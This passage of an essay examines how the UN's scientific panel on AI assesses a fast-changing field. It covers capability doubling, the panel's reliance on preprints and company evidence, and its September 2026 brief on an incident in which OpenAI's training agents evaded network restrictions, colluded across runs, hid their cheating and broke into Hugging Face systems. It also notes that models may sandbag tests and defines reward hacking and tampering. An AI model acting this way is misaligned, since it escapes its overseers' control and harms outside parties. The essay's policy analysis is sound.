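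The older panels also studied physical systems that obey stable laws. The working paper's decay rate for strontium-90 implies a half-life of about 28 years, almost the same figure physicists use today. The ozone technology panels are a closer match for AI because they assessed an industry that was changing as they wrote. But they tracked the replacement of a known set of chemicals, whereas an AI developer can release a model with abilities that nobody had tested when a panel began its draft.

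## Assessing a field that changes within months and whose evidence companies hold

A developer may replace a frontier AI model before researchers finish testing it, whereas climate scientists could spend decades refining their estimate of the same physical quantity. AI researchers also depend on developers for much of their evidence, and outsiders can't examine an unreleased model unless its developer lets them. CFC makers supplied production figures to the ozone assessments, but scientists could measure the gases in the air for themselves.

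### How much changes between reports

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The finding comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time.

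If the trend continues, a simple formula gives the growth over any period:

growth = 2^(months in the period ÷ months per doubling)

| Period | Growth if doubling takes seven months | Growth if doubling takes four months |
|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Nine months | 2.4 times | 4.8 times |
| One year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| Six years | About 1,250 times | About 262,000 times |

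These figures illustrate how quickly an assessment can age and are not a forecast. Suppose that agents can now complete a task that takes a person 16 hours, or two working days. After a year, they could complete one that takes a person between 52 and 128 hours. After six years, the task would take a person about ten years of full-time work at the slower rate and about 2,100 years at the faster one. Nobody could test an AI system on a task that long, and the trend may well break before then. But even at the slower rate, agents would change greatly between one assessment and the next if a panel followed the IPCC's timetable.

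The trend is also getting harder to measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and at least one model had already reached that level. Other tests are becoming too easy to show which model is the most capable. According to the panel, the best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%.

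The doubling rate describes software tasks, and we can't assume that AI in schools or hospitals changes as fast. Evidence on those uses is also often slow to arrive. The panel reported in July 2026 that about a third of teachers used AI, but the figure came from 2024. Publishing more often would not have produced a newer figure without a newer survey of teachers.

The panel calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they make important decisions about AI, but by the time researchers have gathered it, the decisions may come too late. A panel can report new findings faster, but a study of how chatbots affect children over several years will still take years to complete.

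### Annual reports, updates and briefs

The announcement of the July report described the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as a body "designed to move with the technology". The panel would struggle to do that with annual reports alone. The figures in its first report ran through May 2026, and the next report is due in May 2027. By then, at the rates above, agents could complete tasks 3.3 to 8 times as long as those the first report described.

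An annual report also takes much of a year to prepare. Planning for the latest one, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), ran from February to July 2025, according to its contributor pages, and the report came out the following February. Reporting twice a year would leave little time to plan each edition or consult outside experts.

The AI Safety Report publishes "key updates" between editions to keep up with the field. The first appeared in October 2025, nine months after the first full edition, and covered AI capabilities and their implications for risk. An update can revise a part of the report that has aged quickly and leave the rest for the next edition. The UN panel can respond even faster with a thematic brief, because a brief doesn't have to revise an earlier report.

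| Format | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report | Covers the whole field and allows time for several rounds of review | Parts of it may be out of date within months |
| Key update | Revises a fast-changing subject without waiting for the next edition | Has less time for review, and readers can't tell whether subjects it omits have changed |
| Thematic brief | Can reach governments while they are discussing an event | Has little time for outside review and may depend on one incident |

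The panel's July report listed possible subjects for briefs, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI regulation. The list was not meant to be complete, and less than three months later the panel's first brief dealt with misbehaving AI agents instead. A panel that had to follow an approved work programme could not have changed subject so easily. But this freedom may also let news coverage determine what the panel studies, and slow problems such as energy use rarely produce a single dramatic event to attract coverage.

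Publishing early and revising later can make up for some of the missing review. According to the web page for the panel's September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, updated versions will be posted and earlier ones listed. Guterres encouraged experts from frontier AI companies and government safety institutes to engage with the brief, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Their criticism could improve a second version, but ministers and journalists may never read that version.

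The timing did help the brief reach governments. On the day it came out, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control, dpa-AFX reported. Diplomats had presumably negotiated the declaration beforehand, so the brief can't have led to it, but the brief gave those governments something to cite immediately. The findings should also feed into the Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*. In the eight months between the brief and the Dialogue, the length of tasks agents can complete would grow two to four times at the panel's rates, so the panel will probably need an updated version by then.

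### Where the panels get their evidence

The July report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has more than 380 references. Of the first 293, 27 (9%) are preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review, and eight are AI companies' own documents. Preprints are much more common in the section on measuring AI, where they make up 10 of the 17 sources. Some of the preprints may since have passed peer review.

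Preprints can be sound, and a panel that excluded them could say little about current models. But the panel relies on them most in the section where independent checking matters most, and it doesn't tell readers whether it checked them more carefully than journal-reviewed work.

The count also understates the role of companies, because some of the papers have authors who work for AI developers. These companies do some of the best research on how to assess AI developers. The panel discusses two ways to improve the measurement of AI, and its sources include a developer's paper on each: an OpenAI paper on tests based on realistic tasks, and an Anthropic paper on monitoring how people use a system after its release.

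Whether a company is a good source depends on the claim. Six of the eight company documents appear in a passage on the risk limits that developers set for their own models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the obvious sources for what their policies contain. Their documents would be much weaker evidence that the limits are adequate or that the companies keep to them, and the panel points out that nobody outside the companies verifies the limits.

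No comparable count exists for the AI Safety Report, whose rules allow good sources without peer review. It probably relies on preprints at least as heavily, since it covers mainly fast-moving technical subjects. The two bodies' evidence also overlaps. The UN panel states that government experts mainly see the test results developers choose to share, but it cites the 2026 edition of the AI Safety Report for this, so the two reports are not independent evidence for the claim.

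### Criticising self-assessment while relying on it

The UN panel warns that developers largely design the methods for evaluating their own models, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Tucker and colleagues agreed but accused the panel of ignoring its own warning. They wrote that the panel's own claims about AI capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, including benchmark scores and the doubling rate. They wanted the panel to explain how it corrects for this.

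Their description fits some of that evidence better than the rest. METR is not a developer, although it needs companies' cooperation to test models before release. The benchmarks have closer ties to the industry. The panel takes its scores for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, from Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers and is partly owned by Meta. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and had access to many of them. The panel reports a rise in the best FrontierMath score from 19% to 88% without mentioning OpenAI's funding or access.

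A finance minister deciding how much to spend on AI would want to know about these ties, just as a doctor would want to know that a drug company had paid for a trial, even though the ties don't show that any score is wrong. In a short note on each major finding, the panel could state who produced the evidence, who paid for it and whether anyone else had repeated the test. It could do this without new powers or any company's permission.

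Test results can mislead even when the test is run honestly. A model's training data may have included the questions and answers, which inflates its score. The panel also warns that some models may recognise when they are being tested, and could deliberately perform worse in tests of dangerous abilities. UNSCEAR's scientists had trouble obtaining measurements of fallout, but they could assume that measuring it did not change how it behaved.

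### The brief of 21 September 2026

The September brief shows how these problems affect the assessment of a single event. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions, communicated between runs meant to stay separate and tried to hide their cheating. They also broke into some of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, no human directed the individual steps.

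The panel based its account on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. The panel could not start until the companies had disclosed enough. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence of this on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI later admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

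Outsiders then had to wait for details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report but had not given a date. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. The panel had 26 days to work with this account, the fullest of the incident, before releasing its brief. If OpenAI had taken another month, the panel would have had to choose between missing the General Assembly and publishing with much weaker evidence.

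METR's investigators were independent of OpenAI, but the agents had run on OpenAI's systems, so the company held most of the records the investigators needed. Hugging Face provided a partial check because it had its own evidence of the attack and a reason to publish it. If the agents had broken only into OpenAI's systems, outsiders might never have learned of it. Panel members who work for other technology firms could help interpret such evidence, but they couldn't supply OpenAI's records.

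The panel's central argument, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, distinguishes misalignment from mistakes. An AI system that gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge will usually improve as it becomes more competent, but a system that pursues a goal its users don't want may get worse because it also becomes better at reaching that goal. The panel considers the incident a documented example of misalignment.

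The panel describes two ways training can produce such goals. In reward hacking, a system finds a way to earn a high score without doing what its developers intended. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that assigns the score. The panel also argues that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every new pattern, which is a good reason to assess them internationally.

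The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It noted that some experts consider human extinction plausible while others dismiss it, and that no reliable estimate exists. It described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could consider, but it did not recommend a policy or claim that those practices would be enough for more capable agents.

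The brief made no recommendations, but its publicity was less restrained. In its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and panel member Qinghua Lu added that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". dpa-AFX then reported that the panel had called for safeguards to be adapted.

### A failure of alignment or of a company

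On 6 October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson argued that the panel had misdescribed the incident. In their view, OpenAI's system did what the company had built it to do. They say OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts became the logical route. They call this corporate misbehaviour, which they say the panel treats as a technical mystery.

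They also question why the panel chose this case for its first brief. They argue that presenting it as a new kind of risk from agents draws attention away from familiar failures of security and oversight and from the incentives of the company that built the system. They believe governments can already justify holding a company responsible under existing principles of corporate liability, without relying on a disputed theory about catastrophe.

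Critics also object to the panel's language. The brief compares some agents' written reasoning to motivated reasoning in people, and says that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their own reward for the group's benefit, which the agents called a "sacrifice". Tucker and colleagues reply that what agents write reflects what is plausible given a model's training and instructions, and shouldn't be read as a record of intentions.

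The panel's own text contains the best replies. It explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Those choices include the access a company gives its agents and the controls it places on them. This partly answers Salvaggio, who had complained in July that the panel's definition of AI left out the people who make it.

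The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also writes that the incident exposed failures in "network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response", as Common Dreams reported. Those were mainly failures by the people running the systems. In its press release, the panel said the immediate lesson was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". A regulator could quote that statement in a case against OpenAI.

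The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* offers a different reply. It accepts that the AI was in some sense only doing what it was told, but says researchers had always expected misalignment to work that way. In a well-known thought experiment, someone asks an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it destroys the world to get the materials. The critics describe a fixed goal that leads to harmful shortcuts, which is close to this definition of misalignment. Both sides agree on much of what happened and disagree mainly about who should answer for it and what governments should do next.

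The two explanations are compatible. After a bridge collapses, a court can hold the builder responsible while engineers investigate why the steel failed. If governments only punished the company, other developers might still train agents with the same tendencies. If they only paid for alignment research, a company could go on running dangerous tests with poor security.

The critics have a stronger case about the panel's language. Several news organisations repeated the word "sacrifice". Legit.ng wrote that some agents chose to sacrifice themselves to benefit the wider group, but left out the panel's explanation of such terms. The panel could have described what the agents did and put any comparison with human motives in a separate passage, with the reasons for doubting it.

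OpenAI's view of the incident is now close to the panel's. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that OpenAI first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue, and later understood that its models had used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The company was admitting that its training had produced models it couldn't trust, though critics could see this account as convenient, because a problem that affects the whole field spreads the blame. A panel that agrees with the company should show which parts of its conclusion rest on evidence from METR or Hugging Face.

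Liability is also less straightforward than the critics suggest. The panel calls it an established way to make those responsible for unsafe activity bear some of the cost. But it raises difficult questions about what caused a loss, what counts as reasonable care and who pays when the damage is too large for one firm. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a renewed debate in Europe over who is responsible when AI agents cause harm, including during testing and before a product goes on sale. The EU has withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability. The panel could give liability more attention, without recommending a particular law, by comparing how different countries' laws would apply to the break-in.

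### Independent evaluators and rights of access

The July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI contrasts AI with medicines and aircraft, which independent third parties assess using standardised methods. An evaluator who can only send a model questions and read its answers may miss behaviour that the model conceals. The panel describes classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it is being honest. Outsiders can check these classifiers on a closed model only if the company gives trusted evaluators deeper access.

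Companies can grant this access voluntarily, as OpenAI did when it let METR investigate. But they can also refuse, limit what evaluators see or stop cooperating after a critical report. Evaluators who depend on a developer for their next project have a reason to soften their criticism. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure, although the law would have to protect trade secrets and details that could help attackers. The UN panel can't create such a right, so it depends on national governments to do it, especially in the countries where developers are based.

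Jackson and colleagues recommend combining independent evaluation with "tiered disclosure", which gives different audiences different amounts of detail. The public might see a summary of a test, while vetted evaluators examine the model and the full results. This resembles the arrangement for CFC makers' production figures. Tiered disclosure could give a panel better evidence, but outside scientists would have to trust the people who had seen the full results.

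Jackson and colleagues also want institutions that can maintain and update models of AI risk. Such an institution could add new test results and incidents as they arrived, so a panel writing a brief could start from an up-to-date model and spend more of its few weeks on review.

Incident reporting would help with the panel's complaint that nobody sees enough cases. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already maintain databases of AI incidents, and the EU will require providers of high-risk AI systems on its market to report serious incidents. But OpenAI says that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was for internal research only. A reporting rule limited to products on the market could miss a similar incident. A panel would learn about it only if governments also required companies to report incidents during training and testing, and let independent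 evaluators examine the records.
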